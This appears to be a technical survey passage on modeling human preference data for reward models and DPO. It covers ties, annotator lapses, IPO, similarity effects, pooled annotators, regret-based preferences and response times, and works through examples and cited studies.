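Chen and colleagues extended DPO to handle ties in 2024. They replaced its logistic link with the Rao-Kupper or Davidson formulas and set the tie parameters so that equally good answers would tie half the time. Training on a win still widens the gap between the two answers, but training on a tie moves the gap toward zero from either side, which ordinary DPO cannot do.

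The experiments covered translation and summaries of Reddit posts. For translation, a language model translated each sentence 32 ways, and an automatic metric, BLEURT, scored the results. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two different translations with the closest scores formed a tied pair. Ordinary DPO did worse when the training data included the tied pairs, with the slightly higher-scoring output labeled as the winner. The two tie-aware versions of DPO used the same pairs without losing quality. They roughly matched the quality of DPO trained on clear pairs alone and drifted less from the reference model.

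The most revealing results are on translations the policies had not seen. After ordinary DPO on clear pairs alone, with β at 0.1, the average gap on new clear pairs was 8.2. On new tied pairs the average was close to zero, but the standard deviation was 13.2, so the policy treated most ties as near-certain wins for one side or the other. With the Rao-Kupper version, the average on clear pairs was 2.9 and the standard deviation on tied pairs was 1.3. The spread on ties fell from 1.6 times the average clear gap to less than half of it, which uniformly smaller gaps would not explain. Adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO reduced both the average clear gap and the spread on ties, but the spread was still larger, at twice the gap.

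No person reported a tie in these experiments. An automatic metric defined the ties for translation, and the ties for summaries were the pairs on which an earlier DPO model had the smallest gaps. The results show that a policy can learn from labeled ties, but they don't show that annotators' ties follow either formula.

### Should developers discard weak preferences?

Discarding close pairs is common practice. Chen and colleagues cite two examples. Llama 3's developers trained with DPO only on answers labeled "better" or "significantly better" and discarded pairs of similar answers. Qwen2's developers sampled several answers and used the ones a reward model scored highest and lowest. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* likewise discarded more than half of its labels.

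Ordinary DPO did better without tied pairs in Chen and colleagues' tests, which gives some support for dropping them. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) adds a theoretical argument. It gives an upper bound on regret, the reward lost by choosing the answer that an estimated reward ranks first instead of the truly best one. Without further assumptions, the bound grows with the cube root of the squared error in the estimated rewards. If the best answer almost always beats its rivals by a clear margin, the bound is nearly proportional to the squared error. Reducing the squared error a thousandfold then cuts the bound almost a thousandfold instead of tenfold. The result also covers the Rao-Kupper and Davidson models.

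But the theorem assumes that the best answers are clearly better on the same prompts where regret is measured. Deleting close pairs from the training data doesn't change which prompts users will send or how close the possible answers are. The theorem explains why learning is easier when preferences are clear, but it gives little reason to expect that a filtered dataset will lead to better choices on unfiltered prompts.

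Filtering by the annotator's own label also distorts the gaps. In the five-level example, the true odds are 3 to 1. If a developer keeps only "much better" and "much worse", the remaining labels favor the better answer by 25% to 3.6%, or 7 to 1, and the estimated gap rises from 1.10 to 1.95. For a policy trained with β at 0.5, training then multiplies the odds of the better answer by 49 instead of 9. As with dropped ties, the smallest gaps grow by the largest factor (1.8 in this case), so the filter most exaggerates the differences that annotators found hardest to see.

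Choosing pairs by an independent estimate of the gap doesn't cause this distortion, because the annotator's answer doesn't affect whether the pair stays in the data. *ToolRM* (2025), which trains reward models to judge how well AI agents use software tools, chooses pairs this way to balance the data across weak and strong preferences, rather than to remove the weak ones. It measures the strength of each preference by the difference between two rule-based scores. Those scores also supply the labels, so there is no annotator noise to distort, but the same sampling would work with human labels.

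Bıyık and colleagues' preferred method selects questions whose answers the robot can't predict but the person can give confidently. This suggests a better way to choose pairs for annotators, which would exclude pairs whose answers everyone already expects to be equal and pairs with an obvious winner. People in the study found the selected questions easier and preferred the behavior that the robot learned from them.

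There is little reason to delete a weak preference once a developer has paid for it. Under the logistic link, even forced choices between close answers are informative. If the annotator reported a tie or a slight preference, a model with cutpoints can use that report directly. Deletion makes sense mainly when the training method can't represent ties and each pair has only one label. Even then, it leaves mostly pairs with large gaps, where mistaken labels distort the fit most.

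## How do people judge when one answer is much better?

People sometimes pick the worse answer even when the gap is large, because they blink, misread the screen or click the wrong button on easy questions as well as hard ones. The logistic link implies that this almost never happens. Psychophysicists call these errors lapses, and they add a lapse rate to the psychometric function so that the curve can level off below 100%.

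### The effect of one missed trial

Wichmann and Hill (2001), in *The psychometric function I*, show how much one lapse can distort a fitted curve that doesn't allow for lapses. In their example, an observer tries to detect a visual stimulus at six strengths, with 50 forced-choice trials at each. The observer makes no mistakes at the highest strength until the last of the 300 trials, when they blink, have to guess and guess wrong. The score at that strength falls from 100% to 98%, and the slope of the best-fitting curve falls from 1.045 to 0.560. If the fit includes a lapse rate, the slope is 1.062, almost the same as before the blink.

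The slope drops because log-loss heavily penalizes confident wrong predictions. With the ceiling fixed at 100%, the fit can reduce the penalty for that one error only by making the whole curve shallower. One blink at an easy level therefore changes the estimate of how well the observer sees faint stimuli.

Wichmann and Hill chose an extreme case, with the last strength far above the others, so they also ran simulations with seven more ordinary sets of strengths. Ignoring lapses made the slopes up to 30% too shallow. The bias was largest in experiments that included very easy trials. Collecting more data reduced the margin of error but not the bias.

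Assuming a fixed lapse rate worked only when the assumed rate was within about one percentage point of the true one. That accuracy is hard to achieve, since a single observer's fitted rate could vary from 0 to 5% between experiments. *Fitting the psychometric function* also criticizes researchers for setting the lapse rate to zero or a small constant, often without ever checking it. Wichmann and Hill recommend estimating the lapse rate, within tight limits, along with the slope.

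The estimated lapse rate is unreliable because lapses are rare and show up only where performance is otherwise nearly perfect. The website of the Palamedes Toolbox, a software package for fitting these curves, gives an example in which curves with lapse rates of 0 and 0.1 fit the same data about equally well, because a difference in slope compensates for the difference in lapse rate. Wichmann and Hill accept an unreliable lapse estimate because they are interested only in the slope.

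### How lapses compress rewards

In reward modeling, the gaps themselves are inferred from the choices, so lapses distort the gaps instead of the slope.

Suppose an annotator chooses at random on a share λ of comparisons and follows the logistic link on the rest. Random choices favor the better answer half the time, so

P(better answer chosen) = λ/2 + (1 − λ)σ(gap)

When λ is 10%, people choose the better answer at most 95% of the time. Wichmann and Hill define the lapse rate as the difference between that maximum and 100%, so they would call this a lapse rate of 5%. They cap the rate at 6% and write that an observer above the cap needs "extra encouragement, or possibly replacement".

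The table shows the gap that a plain logistic fit would infer from these choice rates if many annotators judged each pair.

| True gap | Better answer chosen (λ = 10%) | Gap inferred (λ = 10%) | Share of gap lost (λ = 10%) | Gap inferred (λ = 2%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61.0% | 0.45 | 10% | 0.49 |
| 1 | 70.8% | 0.89 | 11% | 0.98 |
| 3 | 90.7% | 2.28 | 24% | 2.82 |
| 6 | 94.8% | 2.90 | 52% | 4.38 |
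| 10 | 95.0% | 2.94 | 71% | 4.59 |

Lapses compress large reward gaps far more than small ones. A true gap of 6 is twice a true gap of 3, but its fitted gap is only 1.27 times as large, and no fitted gap can exceed 2.94. Lapses therefore change the relative sizes of gaps, whereas shrinking every gap by 10% would change only the unit of reward.

Answers of intermediate quality reduce the compression. If five other answers divide a gap of 6 into six steps of 1, the fit gives each step 0.89, for a total of 5.3. Comparing the best and worst answers directly gives 2.9. No single set of rewards can match both, so the fitted gap depends on how many close and distant pairs the dataset contains.

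Even a model with the right lapse rate can't measure very large gaps well. With λ at 10%, all gaps of 6 or more produce choice rates within about 0.2 percentage points of the ceiling. With 1,000 judgments of one pair, chance alone typically moves the choice rate by 0.7 points.

### Random responses in reward learning

Early work on learning rewards from comparisons included a lapse term. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari players on people's choices between video clips one to two seconds long. Contractors typically took three to five seconds to choose. The researchers used the Bradley-Terry formula in their reward model, but assumed a 10% chance that the person responded at random, rather than estimating this rate from the contractors' choices. They gave the same reason psychophysicists do, that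 people have a constant probability of error, which doesn't fall to zero when the difference in reward becomes extreme.

The lapse term greatly weakens the influence of wrong clicks on obvious pairs. At a gap of 6, a label for the worse answer has a gradient of almost 1 under the plain logistic loss, but only 0.04 with a 10% lapse term. With that term, the gradient for such labels peaks at a gap of about 1.5 and then shrinks. The drawback is that correct labels also have little effect when the reward model has confidently ranked two answers the wrong way round.

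Assuming too high a lapse rate exaggerates large gaps. Suppose annotators lapse on 2% of comparisons but the developer assumes 10%. A true gap of 3 is then estimated as 4.9. At a true gap of 6, annotators choose the better answer 98.8% of the time, which is above the assumed ceiling of 95%, so the best-fitting gap is infinite.

Lapse rates also differ between people. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, consider the comparisons that ChatGPT occasionally shows its users, who have no obligation to choose carefully. In their model, a user picks the first answer with probability

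1/2 + η(p − 1/2)

where p is the share of the whole population that prefers that answer and η is the user's attentiveness. Setting η to 1 − λ gives the lapse formula above, with p in place of σ(gap). A user with η at 1 chooses as the population does, and one with η at 0 flips a coin.

Choice rates alone can't separate a user's attentiveness from the strength of the population's preference. As Cai and Li point out, a user picks the first answer 60% of the time if 60% of people prefer it and the user is fully attentive, or if everyone prefers it and the user's attentiveness, η, is 0.2. Their solution is to generate the two answers with different language models, one stronger than the other, and have experts label a few dozen pairs to find out how often the stronger model should win. Users who choose the stronger model's answer less often than that are probably less attentive, and the developer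 can leave out their labels.

The method needs many choices from each user. If fully attentive users pick the stronger model 70% of the time, and the developer keeps users who pick it in at least 12 of 20 comparisons, the developer would keep a quarter of the users who click at random and reject 11% of the fully attentive ones. Cai and Li's analysis also assumes that all attentive users pick the stronger model equally often, so someone who reads both answers carefully but prefers the weaker model's style would look careless.

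### When nobody disagrees

Lapses make large gaps look too small, but having too few labels per pair can make gaps look far too large. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a pair in which 80% of people prefer one answer. The correct logistic gap is 1.4, but the logistic fit pushes the gap toward infinity whenever the labels are unanimous. Three annotators will all choose the popular answer about half the time, and a pair with only one label is always unanimous.

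A lapse term doesn't prevent this, because the loss on a unanimous pair still falls as the gap grows. Reward models avoid infinite gaps in practice because they must fit many similar answers at once and because developers limit how closely the models fit the data. Christiano and colleagues, for example, penalized large network weights and adjusted the penalty to keep the loss on held-out comparisons between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that this deliberate underfitting protects the usual two-stage method, and that DPO loses the protection by skipping the reward model. When a preference is unanimous, DPO's best-fitting policy never produces the rejected answer, whatever the value of β.

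Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), was first posted in 2023. It replaces the log-odds of winning with the win rate, which can't exceed 1. Each label then gives the policy's margin a finite target of 1/(2β), and the loss is the squared distance from that target. If a share p of annotators prefer the first of two equally common answers, their conflicting labels average to a margin of (p − 1/2)/β.

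| Win rate | Logistic gap | IPO margin, times β |
|---|---|---|
| 73% | 1 | 0.23 |
| 95% | 3 | 0.45 |
| 99.8% | 6 | 0.50 |
| 100% | Infinite | 0.50 |

IPO removes the infinite gaps by compressing all large gaps, even more than a 10% lapse rate does. This is sensible if a near-unanimous vote mostly reflects a small sample. But it also means IPO can't distinguish an answer that is far better from one that nearly everyone moderately prefers. The original paper compared IPO with DPO only on simple artificial problems.

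*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), an overview of these methods, still presents IPO as a remedy for DPO's overfitting when preferences are deterministic. One proof in *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) keeps rewards finite by assuming that no preference has a probability of exactly 0 or 1. This assumption is reasonable for a whole population, but in a dataset with one label per pair, every observed rate is 0 or 1. DPO can also go wrong when labels aren't unanimous. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) shows that if the policy can't represent the true rewards, DPO's result depends on how often each pair appears in the data and may even reverse some preferences.

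Near-unanimous preferences also make a model's predictions about other pairs unstable. In an example equivalent to one in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024), a terrible answer C loses to A 99% of the time and to B 98% of the time, and nobody has compared A with B. One reward model predicts that A beats C 99.99% of the time, and another predicts 98.01%. Both are within about one percentage point of the data, but the first model predicts that A beats B 99.5% of the time (the paper prints 96%, which doesn't match its own formula), and the second predicts 50%.

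The instability comes from inverting the link at win rates near 100%. Xu and Kankanhalli prove that it affects every smooth, symmetric link that rises from 0 to 1, so switching to the normal link wouldn't remove it. They also used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open language model, on invented preferences among dogs, cats and birds. One preference was fixed at 99%, another varied from 0 to 100%, and the data included no comparisons of the third pair. The trained model's preference on that pair could swing from near 0 to near 1 after comparatively small changes in the data. Some large swings happened where the theory didn't predict them, so the experiment supports the general warning better than the exact formula.

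Xu and Kankanhalli describe a trade-off for developers between representing very strong preferences faithfully and keeping other predictions stable. Comparing two answers directly would avoid the problem for that pair.

### Inattention, disagreement and flat values

We have only indirect evidence of how annotators choose when one answer is much better. In Feng and colleagues' test, the rate of conflicting verdicts on easy pairs was 14.5%. Random choices on 16% of judgments would produce that rate if every pair had an enormous gap in quality and nobody reported a tie. Smaller gaps, position bias and differences in taste probably caused some of the conflicts, so the true lapse rate is likely below 16%.

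Inattention is only one reason why choices might level off below 100%. A minority of annotators may carefully and consistently prefer the other answer. Values may also flatten at the top, because once an answer is correct and clear, further improvements may add little for the reader. The gap in value between two answers would then stop growing even as an outside measure of quality, such as the number of facts included, continues to rise.

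A dissenting minority can produce exactly the same choice rates as inattention. Suppose 95% of annotators follow the logistic link and the other 5% follow it with every preference reversed. The pooled rate is

0.95σ(gap) + 0.05σ(−gap) = 0.05 + 0.9σ(gap)

which is the formula for 10% lapses. No number of single judgments from different people could separate the two explanations.

Repeated judgments could distinguish lapses of attention from a minority who prefer the other answer. If the gap is 6 and people lapse on 10% of judgments, a person who judges the same pair twice makes the same choice 90% of the time, because the lapses fall on different occasions. If a minority prefers the other answer, nearly everyone makes the same choice again. Repeated judgments don't distinguish inattention from flattened values, since choices are noisy in both cases. To tell those apart, a researcher could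 compare the direct gap between two answers with the sum of the smaller gaps between intermediate answers.

| Cause of the ceiling | Same choice on a second judgment | Sum of small gaps, compared with the gap inferred directly |
|---|---|---|
| Inattention | 90% | 5.3 against 2.9 |
| A minority with reversed preferences | 99.5% | 5.3 against 2.9 |
| Values that flatten at the top | 90% | 2.9 against 2.9 |

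Both tests have complications. People may remember their first choice, which would make inattention look like firm disagreement. If the lapses come from one annotator in ten always clicking at random, rather than everyone doing so occasionally, the repeat rate rises to about 95%. The same few people would then account for nearly all the changed choices. Including questions whose answers anyone can check, such as simple sums, would help identify them, because a difference in taste can't explain a wrong choice.

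In the earlier retest, people repeated 74% of their "much better" choices, well below the 90% in the table. This suggests that a stable minority is not the main explanation, although the retest was small and counted ties as changes.

The right correction depends on the cause. If annotators are inattentive, a lapse term recovers the gap they would report when paying attention. If a minority disagrees, the same term recovers the majority's gap but treats the minority's considered choices as noise. If perceived quality levels off, the plain logistic fit is already correct, and a lapse term would add differences in quality that nobody perceives.

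### Do higher stakes reduce lapses?

Researchers usually add a lapse rate to a curve without explaining its size. Zhang (2025), in *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves*, explains it as a rational saving of effort. In this account, attention takes effort, so a person aims only for as much accuracy as the reward for being right justifies.

Let t be the difference between two stimuli, running from clearly in favor of the left option to clearly in favor of the right one. The person picks the right option with probability p(t) and gains u(t) by doing so instead of picking the left. The person chooses the whole curve p(t) to maximize the average over t of

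u(t)p(t) − c · p′(t)² / (p(t)(1 − p(t)))

The second term is a penalty for attention. It depends on p′(t), the slope of the curve, because the curve can be steep only if the person tells neighboring stimuli apart. The constant c sets the size of the penalty.

With a fixed payment for each correct answer and all differences equally likely, the best curve is S-shaped and never reaches 0 or 1. Near-certainty at both ends would require the curve to climb further over the same range of stimuli, and the additional correct answers would not earn enough to justify the extra climb. Some errors therefore remain even on the easiest comparisons. Zhang proves that when the payment rises, the curve becomes steeper in the middle and gets closer to 0 and 1 at the ends.

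The paper illustrates this with a simulation using payments of 20, 40, 80 and 160. As payment rises, the fitted error rate at the easy end, measured as the distance from the ceiling to 100%, falls from 21% to 10%, 3% and 0.9%, and sensitivity roughly doubles. Zhang calculated the best curve for each payment, drew 100 artificial choices at each of 19 stimulus levels and fitted a logistic curve with lapses. Because the choices are simulated and the payments are in arbitrary units, the percentages don't predict how much a bonus would improve real annotators' work.

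The account can't explain every lapse, because some, such as those caused by a sneeze, happen regardless of pay. But if it holds for inattention, the lapse rate depends on the job as much as on the person. An estimate from carefully checked, well-paid annotators would then be too low for volunteers on a public website, and a fixed lapse rate of 10% would suit some datasets much better than others. A researcher could test this by offering different bonuses for accuracy on pairs with checkable answers. Under the ordinary lapse formula, a bonus could reduce errors on obvious pairs without affecting close ones, whereas Zhang's model predicts that it would also improve accuracy on close pairs.

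## Does the size of the gap alone decide how consistent judgments are?

The logistic and normal links both assume that the consistency of judgments depends only on the size of the gap. Experiments with rectangles, phone plans and a delivery game suggest that other factors affect it too.

### Similar options are easier to compare

In 1969, Amos Tversky and Edward Russo published an experiment in which prison inmates looked at pairs of rectangles and picked the larger one. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) highlights three of the rectangles. Two of them, B and C, had equal areas but different shapes, and the inmates chose each half the time. Rectangle A was slightly larger than both and similar in shape to B. The inmates chose A over B 85% of the time, but A over C only 67%, although the difference in area was the same.

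Thurstone's general formula can explain this because it divides the gap by the standard deviation of the difference between the two impressions. Someone who overestimates one tall, thin rectangle will probably overestimate another, so the errors are correlated and partly cancel in the difference. Suppose each impression has a standard deviation of 1 and the gap is 0.62.

| Pair | Correlation of impressions | Variance of the difference | Standard deviation | Larger one chosen |
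|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B (similar shapes) | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 85% |
| A and C (different shapes) | 0 | 2.00 | 1.41 | 67% |

Other correlations would fit too. The data require only that the second standard deviation be about 2.4 times the first.

A Bradley-Terry model can't reproduce these choices. When fitted to equal numbers of all three comparisons, it predicts that A beats B 78% of the time, A beats C 74% of the time, and C beats B 57% of the time. It gives C a higher score than B, though they are the same size, because C loses to A less often. If A had been the smallest rectangle instead of the largest, the same error would have made C's score lower than B's.

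A different link function would not help, because Tversky and Russo proved that choices must obey strong transitivity whenever each option has a single value and the rate of choosing one option over another rises with the first option's value and falls with the second's. That is, if people choose A over B and B over C at least half the time, they must choose A over C at least as often as the higher of those two rates. The inmates' rates were 85% and 50%, so they should have chosen A over C at least 85% of the time.

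The statistician L. J. Savage gave the example of a child who can't decide between a bicycle and a pony. Adding a bell to the bicycle doesn't settle the choice, yet the child instantly prefers the bicycle with the bell to an identical one without it. For chatbot answers, the equivalent of the bell might be a corrected typo. If 95% of annotators prefer the corrected version, the logistic link gives the two versions a gap of about 3, the same gap it gives two quite different answers that also split annotators 95 to 5.

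Economists handle such cases with "moderate utility" models, which divide the gap by a measure of how different the two options are:

P(A over B) = F( (u(A) − u(B)) / d(A, B) )

Here u is an option's value, F is a link function and d is a distance, so the direct route from A to C is never longer than the route through B. Thurstone's model with correlated impressions is a special case. As He and Natenzon proved, a set of choice rates fits this formula exactly when it obeys moderate transitivity. This means that if A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 80%, then A must beat C more than 60% of the time. Strong transitivity would require at least 80%, and weak transitivity only 50%. Moderate transitivity allows the rectangle data, but with five options it permits fewer than one in 17 of the orderings of choice rates that weak transitivity permits.

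A companion paper, *Random Choice and Differentiation* (He and Natenzon, 2023), splits the difference between two options into a difference in quality, v, and a difference in kind, h. The choice rate depends on v/√(v² + h²), so the choice gets easier as v grows and harder as h grows. When h is zero, the fraction equals 1 however small the improvement, and people choose the better option at the highest rate the model allows. This happens with the bicycle with a bell, which nearly everyone chooses, so we can't infer from their choices how much better it is.

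The paper fits this model to 3,744 of Tversky and Russo's trials and finds two S-shaped curves, a steep one for rectangles with the same proportions and a flatter one for the rest. The estimated difference in kind was 0.053 for one pair with the same proportions and 0.269 for a pair with different ones, or about five times as large. (A sentence in the paper reverses the two pairs.)

*Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (Shubatt and Yang, 2024) provides more recent evidence. In one of its examples, a phone plan that costs $11 a month plus $3.45 per gigabyte is easy to compare with one at $10.95 and $4.45, but hard to compare with one at $32 and $1.60. In a large experiment on options with several features, people made errors, and contradicted their own earlier choices, more than four times as often when the ratio of the value gap to the options' dissimilarity was lowest as when it was highest.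 That ratio also falls when the gap itself shrinks, so the fourfold difference overstates the effect of similarity alone. The rectangle experiment isolates the effect better, because the gap stayed the same.

Robotics researchers had already tried to include similarity in models of human choice. In *LESS is More*, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) asked people to pick a route around an obstacle. With one good route on each side, 47.5% went left. When a second group saw two extra routes on the right, 41% went left. Luce's formula predicts 23%, because it counts each similar route as a new option, as with the two cups of coffee. The paper's model, which makes similar routes share their probability, predicts 47.5%, and the difference from 41% was not statistically significant. But this correction matters only with three or more options, because with two it lowers both weights equally and cancels,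 leaving the logistic link unchanged.

### Noise that differs from prompt to prompt

Some questions are also harder to judge than others. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that annotators' responses range from stable preferences to answers that reflect no preference, depending on the task, the content and the person. Suppose the noise in each impression of quality has a standard deviation of 1 for answers about tax forms and 3 for poems. If the quality gap is 2 in both cases, annotators will choose the better tax answer 92% of the time and the better poem 68% of the time. Fitting a plain logistic model to these choices would give gaps of 2.5 for the tax answers and 0.8 for the poems, so the poems would seem closer in quality even though the true gaps are equal.

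In May 2026, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, proposed a reward model with two outputs per answer, a mean r and a standard deviation s. It uses Thurstone's formula without correlation:

P(1 over 2) = Φ( (r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²) )

Fang and colleagues show that comparisons alone don't fully determine an answer's mean and standard deviation, because they leave the zero and the unit of the scale open, as they do for ordinary rewards. Annotators compare answers only within a prompt, so each prompt can have its own unit. The same choices could then come from a prompt with large gaps and noisy judgments or from one with small gaps and precise judgments. When a prompt has only two answers, a single choice rate is the only evidence for two means and two standard deviations. Thurstone could estimate a separate spread for each crime because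 his students compared every crime with all the others.

Fang and colleagues' remedy is to add two yes-or-no labels, called anchors, to individual answers. The labels record whether an answer passes a low bar, τ₁, and a high bar, τ₂. These bars work like criteria in signal detection theory. If z₁ and z₂ are the z values of the two pass rates, then

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s·z₁

For example, if the bars are at −1 and 1, an answer that passes the low bar 93% of the time and the high bar 31% of the time has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1. An answer that passes them 77% and 40% of the time has the same mean but a standard deviation of 2.

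The table shows how often three reward models picked the better answer on two benchmarks. All three were built from the same small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, and an AI judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, supplied the anchors.

| Training data | Benchmark | Bradley-Terry | Mean and variance | Mean and variance with anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | RewardBench | 71.7% | 73.2% | 80.4% |
| MultiPref | PPE-P | 59.3% | 57.7% | 58.2% |
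| HelpSteer3 | RewardBench | 79.4% | 78.7% | 83.8% |
| HelpSteer3 | PPE-P | 60.9% | 60.3% | 61.4% |

Learning a variance without anchors made little difference. With anchors, the gains were large on RewardBench and small or absent on PPE-P. The anchors also gave the model a strong AI system's scores for each answer, which none of the other reward models trained on. Some of the improvement may come from those scores rather than from separating quality from noise. An AI judge's scores may also vary for different reasons than people's judgments do, so the learned variance may not measure how much annotators disagree.

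The variance helped in a test of answer selection, in which a reward model scored several answers to each of 500 prompts and the researchers kept the highest-scoring one. Results improved when the score was the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation, which penalizes answers of uncertain quality. The anchored models also held up better when a small language model was trained against them. In both tests, however, another reward model, not a person, judged the final results.

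### What happens when annotators are pooled

The two annotators from earlier, with reliabilities of 2 and 0.5, each follow a logistic curve, although their average does not. The table shows how often they pick the better answer at several gaps. In the last column, the second annotator has the opposite taste. There, the gap might measure how much more detailed one answer is, with the first annotator preferring detail and the second brevity.

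| Gap | Reliability 2 | Reliability 0.5 | Average, same taste | Average, opposite tastes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 56% | 65% | 58% |
| 1 | 88% | 62% | 75% | 63% |
| 2 | 98% | 73% | 86% | 63% |
| 4 | 99.97% | 88% | 94% | 56% |
| 6 | 99.999% | 95% | 98% | 52% |

When the two annotators share a taste, the average rises quickly at first, mainly because of the more reliable annotator. It then rises slowly toward 100% because the other is less reliable. Fitting a logistic curve to each pair would give a gap of 1.1 where the true gap is 1, and 3.7 where it is 6. Large gaps therefore look compressed, much as they do with lapses, although neither annotator lapses.

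When two annotators have opposite tastes, the average climbs to about 64% as the gap grows, then falls back toward 50%. Both annotators find large differences easier to judge than moderate ones, but a developer who saw only this curve might conclude the opposite. If the annotators were equally reliable, the average would be 50% at every gap.

Pooled choices can also follow a logistic curve perfectly even though no individual's choices do. If all the noise comes from differences between people, as in Zhang and Ying's account, each annotator always gives the same answer to the same comparison, and each person's own curve is a step that jumps from 0 to 100%. A good logistic fit to pooled choices is therefore no evidence that individual annotators are noisy, or that their noise is logistic.

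Pooling people's answers can even leave the group without a consistent ranking. In an example from He and Natenzon, one person ranks three options A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two thirds of them prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Each person is consistent, but no set of scores can reproduce the group's choices. A Bradley-Terry model gives all three options the same score and predicts an even split on every pair.

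Most training pipelines nevertheless fit one reward model to everyone's judgments. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) objects that disagreement can reflect different values, and that several answers to a prompt may be acceptable. The usual correction is to give each annotator a reliability, which can also depend on personal characteristics such as demographics, as Liu and colleagues describe. This correction would fix the first average in the table but not the second, because a positive reliability can weaken a preference but never reverse it. Modeling opposite tastes requires separate rewards. To estimate them, a developer needs to know who made each choice, and response times may also help.

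### Do people judge the result or the decision?

In some tasks, a model may calculate the gap from the wrong quantity. Early work on reward learning, including Christiano and colleagues' experiments with video clips, assumed that people compare the total reward earned during each clip. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) argues that people compare regret, which is how far the behavior falls short of the best possible behavior. In one of its examples, the first clip shows a car speeding toward a brick wall but ends before the crash, and the second shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher total reward, but most viewers would probably prefer the second.

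When actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip is

regret = V(start) − (reward during the clip + V(end))

where V is the most reward anyone could still earn from that point. Suppose a van loses 1 point per move and earns 50 for reaching its destination, which is ten moves away. The best total it can still earn is 40. Two moves toward the destination cost 2 points and leave it in a position worth 42, so the regret is zero. Two moves away also cost 2 points but leave it in a position worth only 38, so the regret is 4. If people compared rewards, they would choose between the two clips at random. If they compared regret, the logistic link implies that 98% would choose the first.

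Knox and colleagues tested this with a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid. They taught people the rules, including a 50-point penalty for hitting a sheep, and asked them to compare short clips. After removing participants who had misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. On choices left out of the fitting, the average log-loss was 0.57 for the model based on regret and 0.62 for the one based on summed reward, compared with 0.69 for guessing. Among pairs of clips with the same difference in summed reward, people tended to favor the clip that improved the van's position more.

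The regret model also needed less data. When Knox and colleagues divided the preferences into sets of roughly 18 to 90, it led to near-optimal driving more often than the summed-reward model did. With sets of about 180 or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving. If anything, the comparison favored summed reward, because the researchers had collected some of the clips specifically to help it. Without those clips, the summed-reward model led to worse driving than moving the van at random.

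The regret model assumes that people can recognize the best behavior. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, object that they often can't, and propose as a compromise that people add the reward in a clip to the reward they expect the same policy to earn afterward. A viewer then has to guess only how the van will keep driving, not how a perfect driver would drive it. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) studies a similar quantity, the reward so far plus the value a person assigns to the final position, and shows that assuming it is safer than assuming regret. If people judge by summed reward, a learner that assumes this quantity can still recover what they want by setting the value of every final position to zero, while a learner that assumes regret may end up with a reward that conflicts with their preferences.

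People also don't always judge by the same quantity. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) shifted people's choices toward either summed reward or regret by displaying that quantity or training people to use it. Changing only the wording of the question also shifted choices in some settings. People trained to use one quantity did not apply it in a new task, possibly because they were tired. When a preference model fits people's choices poorly, the instructions can therefore be at fault as much as the model.

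### When is one gap per pair good enough?

Modest differences in noise do little damage to the usual approach. If the standard deviation of the difference varies by 20% either way, a pair that should split 75 to 25 will split somewhere between 71 to 29 and 80 to 20. Dissimilarity never reverses a preference in moderate utility models, and neither does noise in Fang and colleagues' model, so direct comparisons still identify the better answer, although the estimated size of the gap may be wrong. Learning a variance from comparisons alone also brought no clear gain over the simple model.

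The approximation should work best when all the pairs are about equally hard to compare. One way to do this is to take every pair from the same model, with the same settings and for similar prompts. Mixing lightly edited answers with new ones would break this, as would mixing tax questions with poems. The annotators should also want roughly the same things, because combining opposite tastes can hide or reverse the preferences within each group.

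Summed reward and regret make the same predictions when two pieces of behavior start from the same point, have predictable results and run to the end of the task. Two complete answers to one prompt meet these conditions if the conversation stops there, but two halves of an AI agent's work on a programming task do not. The tidier half may be heading for a dead end, and an annotator who sees this will prefer the other half, even if it has accomplished less so far.

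## Can the strength of a preference be measured without relying on the link?

Suppose annotators choose answer A over B 73% of the time, and C over D 99.8% of the time. The gap between C and D is about six times the gap between A and B under the logistic link, but 4.7 times under the normal link. The ratios differ only because the two links assume different noise. Overlapping comparisons can narrow the range of possible links, but only if the noise is the same for every pair, and the rectangle experiment contradicts that assumption.

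Choice rates may not even show which answer people value more on average. Suppose people value A 1 point more than B on 60% of occasions and 2 points less on the other 40%. A wins most of the choices, but B is better on average by 0.2 points. Such cases can't occur under the logistic and normal links because the noise in both is symmetric.

### What response times add

People usually decide faster when their preference is strong. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021) shows that this regularity can replace an assumption about noise. In the paper's model, a larger difference between two impressions, in either direction, produces a faster choice. A researcher counts how often people have chosen each option within one second, within two seconds and so on. If A is ahead at every point, A has the higher average value, whatever the shape of the noise, because large differences in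 favor of A outnumber equally large ones in favor of B.

In the example above, B's wins come from larger differences, so they arrive sooner. B leads at first and A overtakes it later, so the test is inconclusive, although the choice rate alone would have favored A. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (Echenique, Fallah and Jordan, 2025) points out that this kind of result mainly concerns which option ranks higher. Measuring how much higher requires a model of how long decisions take.

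### The drift-diffusion model

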